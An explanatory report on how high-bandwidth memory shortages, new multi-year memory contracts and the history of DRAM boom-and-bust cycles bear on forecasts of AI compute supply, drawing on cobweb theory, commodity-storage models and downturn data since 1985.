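# Long-term memory and chip contracts and the reliability of AI compute forecasts

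## What is being forecast, and why memory limits it

AI compute is the calculating power of the specialised processors that companies use to train and run AI models. A compute supply forecast estimates how much of it will exist at a future date. These forecasts matter to anyone planning data centres or chip policy, and they are a main input to timeline models, which predict when AI will reach a given ability. The simplest way to forecast supply is to extend the recent trend. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI, finds that the computing power added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

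That growth requires a lot of computer memory, and the memory industry has long swung between shortage and glut. In 2026 the memory makers began moving their largest customers from short agreements to binding contracts of about five years. Micron, the largest American maker, had signed 26 of these contracts by October, according to Evertiq's *Memory boom* (2026). The question is whether the contracts weaken the swings, and whether they make forecasts of AI compute more or less reliable.

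### How an AI chip is put together

Chipmakers start with wafers, thin silicon discs typically 300 mm across, as IAPS's *How AI Chips Are Made* explains. A factory, or fab, prints many copies of a circuit on each wafer, then cuts the wafer into rectangular pieces called dies. An AI chip combines logic dies, which do the arithmetic, with memory dies, which sit beside them and hold the numbers the arithmetic needs. Companies such as Nvidia and Google design the chips, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes nearly all advanced logic dies.

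The memory in question is DRAM, the main working memory of every computer. *The Memory Wall* (Patel, Koch and Tanj, 2024) describes its basic cell as one transistor and one capacitor, which store a single bit as a tiny electric charge. The charge leaks, so the chip has to rewrite each bit many times a second, and it loses everything when the power goes off. NAND flash, the storage memory in solid-state drives, keeps its data without power and costs less, but is too slow to serve as working memory. Three firms, Samsung and SK hynix in South Korea and Micron in the United States, make more than 95% of the world's DRAM and sell much of its NAND.

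AI chips use a form of DRAM called high-bandwidth memory, or HBM. In a server or laptop, ordinary DRAM (DDR5 is the current standard) sits on a circuit board some distance from the processor. HBM makers instead stack the DRAM dies on top of one another. *RoMe* (2025), a paper on memory design for language models, describes a stack with a logic die at the bottom and vertical wires, called through-silicon vias, that connect the dies. A stack usually holds eight or twelve DRAM dies.

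Chipmakers pay for HBM because it is fast. A language model rereads all its stored parameters for each piece of text it produces, and the processor sits idle while it waits for them. Patel, Xie and Bennett (2025), in *Scaling the Memory Wall*, judge that the speed at which memory delivers data, not the speed of the processor, limits most work of this kind. HBM helps because more than a thousand wires link each stack to the processor. Ordinary circuit boards can't carry wires that dense, so TSMC mounts the logic dies and memory stacks side by side on an interposer, a thin layer of silicon wiring. TSMC's process, called CoWoS, is the leading kind of advanced packaging.

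A finished AI chip needs logic dies, HBM and packaging capacity, so the scarcest of the three limits how many chips can be made.

### Why HBM uses three times the wafer

A wafer processed into HBM holds about a third as many usable bits as the same wafer processed into DDR5. Micron's chief executive, Sanjay Mehrotra, gave this ratio in March 2024 for products made on the same fabrication process, according to DIGITIMES. Micron's *Fiscal Q1 2026 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2025) gives a "3-to-1 trade ratio" that rises with each generation of HBM. By August 2026, another Micron executive, Sumit Sadana, expected a ratio of nearly 4 to 1 for HBM4E, which is due to enter production in 2027, according to TrendForce's *Micron Flags HBM4E as Start of Custom HBM Era* (2026).

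Part of the loss comes from the vertical wires, which take up space that could hold memory cells. Patel and colleagues compare SK hynix's DDR4, which stores 0.296 gigabits per square millimetre, with its HBM3, which stores only 0.16, so the DDR4 is 85% denser. Stacking adds further losses. If each bond between layers succeeds 99% of the time, only about 92% of eight-layer stacks come out good, and fewer than 90% of twelve-layer ones. Together, lower density and failed stacks explain a ratio of about two. The rest of Micron's threefold figure most plausibly comes from defects in the dies before stacking, which Patel and colleagues consider the harder problem. ServeTheHome's *Micron Evolving Memory Architectures for AI at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports a talk in which Micron attributed the figure to the combination of design, packaging and manufacturing complexity. Micron gains when buyers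 expect scarcity, so the density comparison is a useful check, and it supports a large part of the figure.

The ratio matters because HBM and ordinary DRAM come from the same wafers. Suppose a maker gets 100 units of memory when it turns every wafer into DDR5. If it moves a fifth of those wafers to HBM at 3 to 1, it gets 80 units of DDR5 and about 7 of HBM, so its total output falls by 13% even though its fabs are as busy as before. These proportions are close to the real ones. *Single 32-bit Sub-Channel DDR5 DIMMs* (2026), an engineering paper on cheaper memory modules, cites a projection that AI-related DRAM would take about 20% of global wafer output in 2026. Makers of phones, cars and games consoles buy from the same three firms, and Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) notes that they paid higher prices in 2025 because of AI.

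Total memory supply grows slowly. The industry tracks it by bit growth, the yearly increase in the quantity of memory shipped. According to Evertiq, Micron expects DRAM bit growth in the low 20s of percent in both 2027 and 2028 and sees no date at which supply will catch up with demand. By contrast, the amount of AI computing power added each year is growing by about 150% annually. Both rates can continue only while AI takes a rising share of the world's DRAM or designers get more computing power out of each bit.

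### How scarce each part is

Epoch AI estimates that the four largest designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used over 90% of the world's 2025 supply of both HBM and CoWoS packaging, but only about 12% of the supply of advanced logic dies.

To get these shares, the researchers divided estimated use by estimated supply. For logic supply, they divided TSMC's revenue from its most advanced processes by the price of a wafer, then scaled the result up to cover TSMC's few competitors. For packaging, they used industry estimates of TSMC's monthly capacity. For HBM, they used Micron's figures for the size of the market in dollars, $18 billion in 2024 and $35 billion in 2025. To estimate use, they inferred the number of chips from the designers' revenue, added unsold stock for Nvidia and AMD, and converted chips into components using each model's specifications. They also adjusted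 the supply figures for production delays, because a logic die leaves the fab roughly 16 weeks before the finished chip ships and packaging happens about 8 weeks before. They then ran a simulation that drew each uncertain number at random from a plausible range, which gave a median and a 90% interval.

The chip count is the least reliable input, because companies publish revenue and not units. The HBM share also depends heavily on one supplier's view of the market. Still, errors in these inputs are unlikely to close a gap between 12% and 90%. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) gives slightly different numbers, about 11% for logic and 80–85% for packaging after TSMC expanded its capacity during 2025, but the gap is similarly large.

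AI chip designers who want more logic dies can outbid the makers of phones and laptops, who use most of them, but they have nobody left to outbid for HBM or CoWoS packaging. AI's high share of HBM does not by itself prove a shortage, because HBM has almost no use outside AI chips, and AI designers would buy nearly all of it even in a glut. The behaviour of buyers and sellers is better evidence. Epoch AI reports that all three HBM makers have effectively sold out, and that large customers have reportedly offered to pay for new SK hynix production lines and the lithography machines for those lines. It says packaging was the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025, memory took over during 2025, and the memory shortage should last through 2027. The supply of advanced logic may tighten next, as new chips such as Nvidia's Rubin move to a process on which AI makes up more of the demand.

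Memory makers can increase HBM supply somewhat by converting ordinary DRAM lines. Conversion requires extra tools to form the vertical wires, and in 2025 Patel and colleagues called those tools the main obstacle. So stacking equipment limits HBM supply in the short run, and the total number of DRAM wafers limits it in the longer run.

Cost estimates support the same conclusion. Epoch AI estimates that memory's share of the same four designers' spending on chip components rose from 52% in the first quarter of 2024 to 63% in the last quarter of 2025. The range below for each component's share reflects uncertainty in that component's cost alone.

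| Component | First quarter of 2024 | Fourth quarter of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Memory (HBM) | 52% (48–56%) | 63% (60–67%) |
| Logic dies | 14% (12–17%) | 13% (10–16%) |
| Packaging | 19% (14–24%) | 15% (11–19%) |
| Other parts | 15% (13–18%) | 10% (8–10%) |

If every cost estimate is wrong in the least favorable direction, the ranges for memory's share widen to 42–62% and 54–73%, which overlap. The rise is therefore probable, but its exact size is uncertain. One cause is that newer chips carry more memory. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes of HBM, about twice the H200's 141. Total spending on components rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and HBM accounted for about $20 billion of the increase.

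### Money, chips and computing power

Those are sums of money, and spending, the number of chips and total computing power do not grow at the same rate.

Revenue and spending can rise with prices even when output doesn't. Micron's DRAM revenue rose 27% in one quarter of 2026, but Evertiq reports that prices rose by a percentage in the high teens and the quantity shipped by only about 5%. Using revenue to measure supply would have overstated its growth several times over. Dollar totals also differ in scope. Epoch AI's component figures cover only the chip itself, while the capital expenditure (spending on long-lived assets) that cloud companies announce also includes networking, cooling, buildings and power.

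The number of chips shipped and their total computing power can grow at different rates, because some chips are more powerful than others. Epoch AI's *AI chips* records that Broadcom, which supplies Google with its TPU processors, shipped about 65% more of them in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, while the computing power in those shipments doubled because Google was moving to a more powerful model.

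Analysts add up different kinds of chips by converting them into H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of a single Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip released in 2022. The compute stock is the total computing power installed at a given time. In January 2026 Epoch AI put the stock at more than 15 million H100-equivalents, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). Epoch AI works from sales, so its figure can include chips that are still in a warehouse waiting for a building or an electricity supply.

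A forecaster also has to distinguish the stock from the yearly additions to it. The growth rate of 2.5 times a year applies to the additions. If additions stopped growing for a year, the stock would still rise by as much as it had the year before. Chip production would have to fall very far before the stock began to shrink.

The H100-equivalent counts arithmetic and ignores memory. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while computing power alone grew 2.6 times. Its index of that capacity includes memory and the links between chips as well as arithmetic. Capacity could also fall behind computing power if designers responded to a memory shortage by putting less HBM on each chip, and a count in H100-equivalents would not show it.

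### Two opposed readings of the contracts

Fortune (2026) called memory the most brutally cyclical corner of the chip business, where prices jump, makers build too much, the new supply arrives all at once, prices collapse, and makers cut back until the next shortage. These cutbacks could hurt AI, because if makers cancel fabs in a slump, there is less memory some years later and so fewer AI chips. A forecaster who gives weight to this history might predict an interruption to compute growth around the end of the decade.

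On one reading, the contracts make that forecaster wrong. Buyers have promised to take set volumes for years ahead, and some have paid in advance, so memory makers can keep building through a temporary drop in demand without betting on next year's price. The usual bust would then be shallower or not happen, and extending the recent trend would give a better forecast than relying on the industry's history. Some analysts cited by Fortune in June 2026 thought Micron's new arrangements could change how investors see memory for a generation.

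The opposite reading is that the contracts make the smooth line less reliable. Guaranteed sales may lead makers to build more than they otherwise would, and buyers afraid of missing out may commit to more than they need, making the glut later and larger. The buyers are also a small group of companies whose fortunes depend on AI. In June 2026 Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that the combined capital expenditure of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of that year. If these firms all cut back at once, the contracts would hold only if the firms were still willing and able to pay. Forecasts would then have one large error that nobody sees in advance, in place of the many small ones that used to appear every few years.

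The case for calmer growth depends mostly on what caused past busts, how much of the makers' output the contracts cover, how hard the contracts are to escape, and how buyers treated similar promises when prices last fell. The case that risk has built up depends on the buyers' finances and on how much new capacity makers have started to build because of the contracts. Either way, the effect on forecasts could be small if memory prices can swing widely without much changing the number of AI chips, or if forecasters never allowed for a bust.

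## Why commodity markets swing from shortage to glut

Fortune's account of the memory chip market, in which high prices lead makers to build too much, is a version of a theory economists developed for farm prices in the 1930s. Farmers decide how much to plant or breed months before they sell, so this year's price shapes next year's supply. Jan Tinbergen, Henry Schultz and Umberto Ricci each published the idea in 1930, according to *Cobweb Theory, Market Stability, and Price Expectations* (Poitras, 2023). Nicholas Kaldor named it the cobweb theorem in 1934, after the pattern that successive prices and quantities trace on a supply-and-demand diagram. In *The Cobweb Theorem*, Ezekiel (1938) set out its three cases, in which price swings fade, repeat or grow. Writing during the Depression, he concluded that even perfect competition gives a market no "automatic self-regulating mechanism".

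### The cobweb model

Suppose buyers of a crop that can't be stored want Q = 120 − 2P units when the price is P dollars. Growers choose their output a season ahead and assume that the current price will last, so they bring Q = 15 + 1.5 × last season's P to market. The price then moves until buyers take the whole crop.

In equilibrium, the price stays the same from one season to the next. That requires 120 − 2P = 15 + 1.5P, which gives P = 30 and sales of 60 units.

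Suppose bad weather cuts one crop to 20 units, and the price rises to 50. Growers plan the next crop for a price of 50 and harvest 15 + 1.5 × 50 = 90 units, which buyers will take only at a price of 15. Growers then plan for a price of 15 and harvest 37.5 units, and the price jumps to 41.25. The next crop, 76.9 units, sells for 21.56.

The price lands on alternate sides of 30, and the gap shrinks each time, from 20 to 15 to 11.25 to 8.44. Each gap is 0.75 times the one before. An extra dollar on the price makes growers add 1.5 units, and buyers absorb each extra unit only if the price drops by half a dollar, so the next price falls by 0.75. If supply rises by s units per dollar and demand falls by d units per dollar, then

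next gap = −(s/d) × this gap,

and after n seasons the gap is (−s/d)ⁿ times the first one. The ratio of the supply slope to the demand slope therefore decides what happens. Below one, as here, the swings fade. At exactly one they never stop: with supply of Q = 2P the equilibrium is still 30, but a price of 50 leads to 10, then 50, then 10 again. With a supply slope of 2.5 and the same equilibrium, a gap of only 4 dollars becomes 5, then 6.25, then 7.81.

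So a market is least stable when producers respond strongly to price and buyers respond weakly. Ricci pointed to the American economist Henry Moore, who had estimated slopes for potatoes of about 0.70 for demand and 0.80 for supply, and believed he had shown how the market returns to balance. But the ratio of the supply slope to the demand slope is 1.14, which means the swings keep growing.

Ezekiel, as quoted by Poitras, thought the theory applied only under three conditions. Producers must be small competitors who expect present prices to continue and ignore their own effect on the market. They must need at least one full period to change output. The available supply must set the price. The memory market easily meets the second condition and roughly meets the third. It fails the first, because each of the three big DRAM makers knows that its output moves the price.

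The cobweb model is weaker on timing. It predicts a cycle of two production periods, one high and one low. Pigs took about 12 months to reach market weight, which implies a two-year cycle, but the actual hog cycle lasted about four years. Larson (1967), in *The Quiddity of the Cobweb Theorem*, explained the difference by assuming that farmers expand their herds while pigs are profitable and shrink them while pigs lose money, instead of picking a new level of output each season. Planned output then rises as long as the price is above normal and peaks when the price falls back to normal. That peak reaches the market one production period later, when the price is at its lowest. One period is therefore a quarter of the cycle, which makes the full cycle about four years for hogs.

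Larson's rule fits memory makers better than the cobweb rule because they add new fabs to the ones they already have. The choice of rule affects when to expect a bust. If new capacity took two years to arrive, the cobweb rule would produce a four-year cycle and Larson's rule an eight-year one.

### Muth's objection

The growers in the example make the same mistake every season. They expect 50 and get 15, then expect 15 and get 41.25. Muth (1961), in *Rational Expectations and the Theory of Price Movements*, argued that errors like these can't last. Anyone who understood the market could profit from them by speculating in the crop, running a farm or selling forecasts. Once people have taken those opportunities, producers' expectations should on average match what the correct theory predicts. Economists call this rational expectations.

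In the example, growers who know both equations look for a price that will come true if everyone plans for it, and the only such price is 30. After the bad harvest they plant enough for 60 units, the price returns to 30 a season later, and the cycle disappears.

In 1958, Marc Nerlove proposed a rule between these extremes, in which producers correct their forecast by a fraction of their last error. The table applies all three rules to the same bad harvest.

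| Season | Price if growers expect last season's price | Price if growers correct half their last error | Price if growers know the market |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.00 | 50.00 | 50.00 |
| 2 | 15.00 | 22.50 | 30.00 |
| 3 | 41.25 | 29.06 | 30.00 |
| 4 | 21.56 | 29.88 | 30.00 |
| 5 | 36.33 | 29.99 | 30.00 |

Even a modest amount of learning removes most of the cycle. Evidence on farmers also supported Muth, who cited studies in which producers' average forecasts were considerably more accurate than simple extrapolation. Reported forecasts tended to move in the same direction as the later price but not far enough, whereas the cobweb requires them to move in the opposite direction. But Larson cites a study in which yearly swings in onions came close to a textbook cobweb, and Nerlove's own estimates for 1909–1932 suggested that cotton and corn were stable but wheat was not.

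Muth also gave a reason to distrust apparent cycles in price charts. Eugen Slutzky and George Udny Yule had shown that averaging random shocks over a few periods can produce waves that look very regular. Even a series with no pattern peaks every three periods on average. An industry whose yearly results peak every three or four years may therefore have no cobweb cycle.

A separate argument, by Norman Buchanan in 1939, leads to a similar conclusion. In the case where the price alternates between 50 and 10, growers sell 20 units at the high price and 100 at the low one. If each unit costs 30 to produce, they make 400 in a good season and lose 2,000 in a bad one. Producers can't sustain these losses, so some leave. Memory makers did leave. Patel, Wang and Xie (2026), in *Memory Mania*, count about 20 meaningful DRAM suppliers in the mid-1990s and three or four now. The survivors did not escape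 the cycle, which suggests that something other than naive forecasting keeps it going.

Muth claimed only that firms' individual forecasting errors cancel out unless firms make the same ones. Gluts can still happen if nobody could have foreseen them, or if most of the industry is wrong in the same direction.

### Why gluts happen anyway

Time to build, the delay between deciding to add capacity and selling its output, is enough to cause unforeseen gluts even when producers make no mistakes. In the earlier example, the market is in balance at a price of 30, with 60 units on the way. If demand then falls without warning to Q = 99 − 2P, well-informed producers can work out at once that the new equilibrium is 51 units at a price of 24. But the 60 units already in production sell for only 19.50, and the price stays there until output planned after the fall reaches the market. The slump therefore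 lasts as long as the lag, whether that is one season or three.

*Time to Build and Fluctuations in Bulk Shipping* (Kalouptsidi, 2014) measured this effect for the ships that carry coal, ore and grain. Shipyards take a long time to build a ship, and longer in a boom because their order books fill up. Kalouptsidi modelled owners' decisions to buy and scrap ships, and used second-hand ship prices to estimate what a ship is worth to its owner. She then compared the industry under three assumptions: delays that lengthen in booms, constant delays and no delays. Each step towards faster building lowered prices, but raised investment and made it more volatile. An earlier version, *Time to Build and Shipping Prices* (Kalouptsidi, 2011), reported that shorter delays also reduce the volatility of prices.

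So delay makes prices swing more and investment swing less. If memory works the same way, its prices are a poor guide to how much the amount of new capacity will vary, and AI compute depends on that amount.

Greenwood and Hanson (2015), in *Waves in Ship Prices and Investment*, looked instead for errors that firms share. In their model, shipping firms assume a burst of demand will last longer than it does, and they partly overlook the new ships their competitors will order in response. Firms therefore overpay for ships and order too many in booms, and then earn poor returns. When Greenwood and Hanson fitted the model to the data, modest errors of these two kinds were enough to make prices and investment far more volatile.

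The same numerical market shows how the two errors add up. Suppose demand jumps to Q = 155 − 2P while only 60 units are arriving, so the price rises to 47.50. Half of the jump will fade by next season. Producers who knew that would plan for a price of 35 and get it. Now suppose they expect the whole jump to last and count on only half of their rivals' actual expansion. They plan for a price of about 42.70 and bring 79 units to market, and the price falls to about 29.20. That is lower than before the boom, even though demand is still stronger.

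This answers Muth's objection only if insiders who know better can't correct the error. A shipowner who expects a glut can sell ships, but a memory maker has a weaker remedy, because building less doesn't stop its rivals from building.

Storage also affects the swings, mostly by dampening them. Speculators buy when the price is low and sell when it is high, which spreads a shock over several periods. In the cobweb example, a glut of 90 units sold for 15. If traders could hold stock for one season at no cost, and growers knew about the stock, traders would buy about 19 units and the price would be about 24.50 in both seasons.

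Storage can't relieve a shortage once the warehouses are empty, because nobody can borrow units from next year's crop. Deaton and Laroque (1992), in *On the Behaviour of Commodity Prices*, built this limit into a model of thirteen commodities. It explains why prices are usually fairly smooth but on rare occasions spike. It also explains why the high prices that start an overbuilding cycle can be so extreme, though not the cycle itself.

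Commodity prices tend to stay high or low from one year to the next, and economists still disagree about how much of this persistence storage explains. Deaton and Laroque (1996), in *Competitive Storage and Commodity Price Dynamics*, concluded that storage alone can't explain it. Cafiero, Bobenrieth and colleagues (2011), in *The empirical relevance of the competitive storage model*, replied that a simple version of the same model can produce it with parameters that give realistic price swings. Either way, the persistence is evidence against the simple cobweb model, in which high and low prices alternate every period.

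Memory chips can be stored without spoiling, but they lose value as better ones appear, so holding them for years is expensive. Patel and colleagues describe short-term inventories as the only source of flexibility in supply.

### What is special about chip fabs

A memory fab costs billions of dollars and takes years to build and bring to full output. Once it is built, most of that cost is sunk, so the owner can't recover it by shutting the fab. Suppose a unit of memory costs $10 to make, of which $6 covers the building and machines and $4 is the cash cost of running them. If the price falls to $7, the owner loses $3 on each unit sold but would lose $6 on each unit it stopped making. The owner does better to keep producing at any price above $4.

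This changes how a glut ends. In the cobweb example, growers respond to a price of 15 by cutting output from 90 units to 37.5, and the next season brings a shortage. Fab owners would keep making close to 90 units, and the price would return to 30 only when buyers wanted 30 more units at every price. Larson quotes J. M. Cassels's observation that a short-run supply curve has two distinct parts, one for expanding beyond current output and one for contracting below it. For memory, the contracting part is nearly vertical until the price falls close to the cash cost.

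Makers eventually cut output. Patel and colleagues estimate that they use roughly 95% of capacity at the top of the cycle and as little as 50% in severe downturns. Each cut spreads fixed costs over fewer chips, so profits fall fastest when makers most need cash.

Unit costs also fall with experience. A new manufacturing process produces many defective chips at first, and fewer as engineers learn. Newer processes also fit more bits on a wafer. Samsung's 1c process yields about 70% more bits per wafer than its older 1a process, if both have the same share of defects. Makers keep switching to new processes in a slump because their survival depends on low costs, so the supply of bits can grow strongly even after they stop building factories. A maker that falls behind sells less, has less cash for the next process and falls further behind. Patel and colleagues blame this spiral for many of the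 industry's bankruptcies.

That spiral helps explain why makers might build into a glut they can see coming. Patel and colleagues find that in almost every memory cycle of the past three decades, investors anticipated the turn before the makers' earnings peaked, so the information was available. But a maker that holds back alone still suffers the low prices its rivals' chips cause, and it also gives up market share and experience. Building can therefore be the better choice for each firm even when the result is bad for all of them.

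This cause has weakened somewhat. DRAM density has only about doubled in the past decade, while at the industry's fastest it grew a hundredfold per decade. Supply and prices now depend more on new fabs than on better processes, which makes the third feature of fabs more important.

Makers add capacity one large fab at a time, so they can't match demand by adding a little each month. If a shortage leaves room for one fab and each of the three makers builds one, the industry ends up with two too many. As Poitras recounts, Austin Wright showed in 1953 that a market is stable, even when supply responds strongly to price, if producers can adjust what they sell in small steps, and that the instability of the cobweb returns only when they can't.

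The small number of makers could instead dampen these swings. A firm with a third of the market bears a large part of any price fall it causes, and it has only two serious rivals to watch. That should make it more careful than a wheat farmer and less likely to overlook what its competitors are planning. We can't tell from theory alone how far this caution outweighs the fear of losing market share.

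### Booms that look alike

This is an investment cycle, in which high prices lead to new capacity that later causes low prices. Other kinds of boom can look the same on a price chart but have different causes and lengths.

An inventory cycle can happen without anyone building new production capacity. A server maker that uses 100 units of memory a quarter and keeps 50 in stock might become nervous about shortages and decide to keep 100. It would order 150 units the next quarter, then return to ordering 100. When it stopped worrying and let its stock run back down to 50, it would order only 50 units that quarter. Its orders would have fallen by two-thirds from their peak, even though its use of memory never changed.

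Double ordering makes this worse. A buyer that needs 100 units may order 100 from each of two or three suppliers and plan to cancel whatever it doesn't need. Patel and colleagues report that computer makers, cloud companies and distributors did this widely during the Covid-19 pandemic, with some placing years' worth of orders, and that memory makers struggled to tell real demand from panic. An inventory cycle can end within a few quarters, but it becomes an investment cycle if makers build fabs to meet the inflated orders.

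A one-off demand shock starts outside the industry, as when pandemic lockdowns suddenly raised sales of laptops and servers. Prices rise because supply is slow to respond, then return to normal as the shock passes, even if no maker has overbuilt. Jacks and Stuermer, in *Dry Bulk Shipping and the Evolution of Maritime Transport Costs, 1850-2020*, found that demand shocks were by far the main cause of booms and busts in freight rates, and that supply shocks had become less important over time. This is evidence against explaining every shipping bust by overbuilding, but it is consistent with explanations based on time to build, because a demand shock moves prices that much only when supply can't follow quickly.

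"Supercycle" usually refers to a long period in which demand grows faster than producers can add capacity, keeping prices high for years. The memory industry uses the word more loosely. Patel and colleagues apply it to the Windows PC boom of 1993 and the boom of 2017–2018, and say that earlier memory supercycles tended to peak and turn down within one or two years. They expect the AI-driven one to be larger and longer. Sustained demand would delay a glut but not remove its causes. If makers size their fabs for demand that doubles every year, they will have too much capacity even if demand grows by half.

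The current boom could be several of these at once. AI may have raised demand permanently while nervous buyers are also stockpiling, and manufacturers may be starting to build fabs in response to both.

### The causes to test

Each cause below should leave a different pattern in the data on memory.

1. Slow supply. New capacity arrives years after the price rise that prompted it, and gluts begin at around the time it arrives.
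2. Buyers who respond weakly to price. Prices move by much more than the quantity sold.
3. Over-extrapolation. Makers invest most when prices are highest, and the forecasts they make at that time turn out too high.
4. Neglect of rivals' investment. Makers announce expansions at about the same time, and the combined capacity exceeds what the market can absorb at a profitable price.
5. Sunk costs. Output holds up long after prices start to fall, and makers cut it only when prices approach the cash cost.
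6. Falling unit cost with experience. The number of bits per wafer keeps rising through a slump, even when makers have stopped adding wafers.
7. Large, indivisible fabs. Capacity rises in big steps, and several makers take a step in the same shortage.
8. Thin inventories. The sharpest price rises come when stocks are nearly empty.
9. Hoarding and double ordering. Orders run ahead of customers' real use of memory and then drop below it, while use itself stays steady.
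10. Demand shocks. Prices turn after a sudden change in what customers need, without an earlier surge of investment.

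## What forty years of DRAM data show

DRAM downturns have come at uneven intervals, though many people who follow the chip industry think its booms and busts keep to a timetable. Foremski, who had covered the industry for more than 25 years, put the interval at around four years in *The Chip Industry's Boom And Bust Cycles*. Because the intervals vary, a forecaster cannot use a fixed cycle to date the next glut and allow for it in a projection of AI compute. In most of the downturns with good data, makers sold far more memory each year while its price collapsed.

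### Eight downturns since 1985

DRAM has had eight main downturns since 1985, though the count depends on how you define a downturn. The figures for these downturns come from sources that measure different things.

For the first three, Tan and Mathews (2007), in *Cyclical Dynamics in Three Industries*, dated the peaks and troughs from worldwide sales of all chips, of which DRAM is only a part. They measured depth as the swing in sales against a trend line. A 53-point swing could be a move from 25% above trend to 28% below it, so it can't be read as a 53% fall in revenue.

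Many of the later figures cover Micron alone. They come from its *Form 10-K* (2009), an annual report to US regulators, a 2012 results statement that the hardware site TechPowerUp reprinted, and *Increasing demand and disciplined supply improving industry outlook* (2023), which combines DRAM with NAND. Tech Monitor reported Micron's price for 1997. Micron's fiscal year ends around the start of September, and its sales can grow faster or slower than the industry's when it gains or loses customers.

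The 2016 figures cover the whole industry. *Are the Major DRAM Suppliers Stunting DRAM Demand?* (2018), by the market research firm IC Insights, reports that revenue fell 8% while bit volume grew 40%, so the price per bit fell 34% (0.92 ÷ 1.40 = 0.66). The same calculation reproduces the 47% price rise that IC Insights published for 2017.

The length for 2007–09 is the number of consecutive loss-making quarters that Lee (2015) counted among DRAM makers in *The Chicken Game and the Amplified Semiconductor Cycle*. The sources usually give the direction of capital spending but not the amount. For example, a market commentary on the website of Cadence, which sells chip-design software, mentions cuts for 2009 but gives no figure. A dash in the table marks a missing figure, not a zero.

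| Downturn | Price per bit | Revenue | Bits sold | Capital spending | Peak to trough | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1985–86 | — | 53-point swing (all chips) | — | Peaked in 1984 (all chips) | 5 quarters (all chips) | Tan and Mathews |
| 1996–98 | −75% (Micron, fiscal 1997) | 41-point swing (all chips) | — | Peaked in 1995 (all chips) | 12 quarters (all chips) | Tech Monitor; Tan and Mathews |
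| 2001 | — | 63-point swing (all chips) | — | Peaked in 2000 (all chips) | 5 quarters (all chips) | Tan and Mathews |
| 2007–09 | −51%, then −52% (Micron, fiscal 2008 and 2009) | −15%, then −23% (Micron DRAM) | +70%, then +56% (Micron) | Fell in 2009 | 7 quarters of losses | Micron; Lee; Cadence |
| 2011–12 | −45% (Micron, fiscal 2012) | −12% (Micron DRAM) | +59% (Micron) | — | About 2 years | TechPowerUp; Patel and colleagues |
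| 2015–16 | −34% (industry, 2016) | −8% (industry) | +40% (industry) | — | — | IC Insights |
| 2018–19 | — | — | — | — | — | — |
| 2022–23 | — | −49% (Micron, DRAM and NAND, fiscal 2023) | Micron expected its output to shrink | Micron planned cuts | 3 quarters (Micron's revenue) | Micron; TechPowerUp |

The 2018–19 row is empty because the sources describe that downturn but don't measure it. Patel and colleagues place the peak in the second half of 2018 and blame the downturn on new capacity and slower buying by hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest cloud data centres.

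The best-described shift from shortage to glut led to the 1996–98 downturn. Windows raised the memory in a typical PC from 1–2 megabytes to 4–8, just as makers were coming out of a long slump in which they had added little capacity. Demand exceeded supply in 1993 and 1994, and the leading makers' gross margin (the share of revenue left after production costs) rose well above 50%. Japanese and Korean firms responded by building fabs. Chip companies announced about 50 new fabs in 1995 and 1996, when the shortage was already turning into a glut. The glut cut prices by more than 60%, according to Patel and colleagues.

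Tan and Mathews found that the chip industry's capital spending peaked in 1984, 1988, 1995 and 2000, the same years as its sales. Companies would spend this way if they expected good conditions to last.

### Prices fell while output grew

For forecasting the supply of AI chips, the quantity of memory matters more than its price. In Micron's 2009 fiscal year, the price of its DRAM fell 52% per gigabit, and Micron sold 56% more gigabits. It closed its old DRAM lines in Boise, Idaho, and slowed some of its other plants, yet its DRAM output rose 52%, mainly because newer processes put more bits on each wafer. Its 2008 and 2012 fiscal years followed the same pattern.

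Industry figures show that DRAM output grew twice as fast in the 2016 slump as in the 2017 boom. In 2016 buyers took 40% more bits than the year before and paid 8% less in total. In 2017 bit growth fell to 20%, while the price per bit rose 47%, the largest annual rise since 1978.

IC Insights thinks part of the 2017 slowdown came from buyers who used less memory because it cost more. Its evidence is a correlation of −0.88 between the monthly price and yearly bit growth from January 2017 to January 2018, along with rumours that some phone makers would put 4 gigabytes in their next models instead of 5. Thirteen months of data from a single boom can't settle the matter, and the same correlation would appear if memory makers had supplied less and the price had risen as a result.

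Wafer output did fall in the worst slump. Lee lists the capacity and utilisation of ten DRAM makers in March 2009. Weighting utilisation by capacity gives an average of about 67%, so about a third of the industry's most modern capacity stood idle. Samsung, Hynix, Micron and Japan's Elpida together ran at about 84%, and the six Taiwanese firms at about 39%. If every maker had gained roughly 50% more bits per wafer that year, as Micron did, running a third fewer wafers would have left total bit output about flat for a few months.

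The 2022–23 downturn is the clearest case of a maker choosing to cut production. Micron announced it would start about 20% fewer wafers than in the quarter ending in September 2022 (release reprinted by TechPowerUp). It applied the cut to every process with meaningful output, including the newest, and expected its supply of bits to fall in 2023. By June 2023 the cut was approaching 30% (Micron, *Further reducing wafer starts to approach 30% in both DRAM and NAND*, 2023).

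Only four of the eight downturns have usable output figures. In three of them, bit output grew by 40% or more a year. In the fourth, one of the three main makers planned to produce less than the year before. Memory would have been plentiful for buyers in most past busts. The danger to later supply comes from the investment that makers cancel during downturns.

### Slower growth in output and slower falls in price

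IC Insights calculates that the price per bit of DRAM fell by an average of 33% a year from 1978 to 2012, but by only 3% a year from 2012 to 2017. AI Impacts' *Trends in DRAM price per gigabyte* finds similar long-run declines in two other datasets, of 36% a year from 1957 to 2018 and 33% a year from 1991 to 2019. From 2010 onward, prices in those datasets fell by 15% and 12% a year.

The 3% and 12–15% figures differ mostly because the period behind the 3% figure ends in 2017, a boom year. Without that year's 47% rise, the IC Insights figures imply that prices fell about 13% a year from 2012 to 2016, in line with AI Impacts. The underlying trend has therefore slowed by more than half, but less than the 3% figure suggests. AI Impacts did not check where one of its datasets came from and warns that the two may share sources, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

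These are prices, which match costs only over long periods. Over decades, competition among makers should keep the two close, and the slower decline in prices fits the slower gains in DRAM density.

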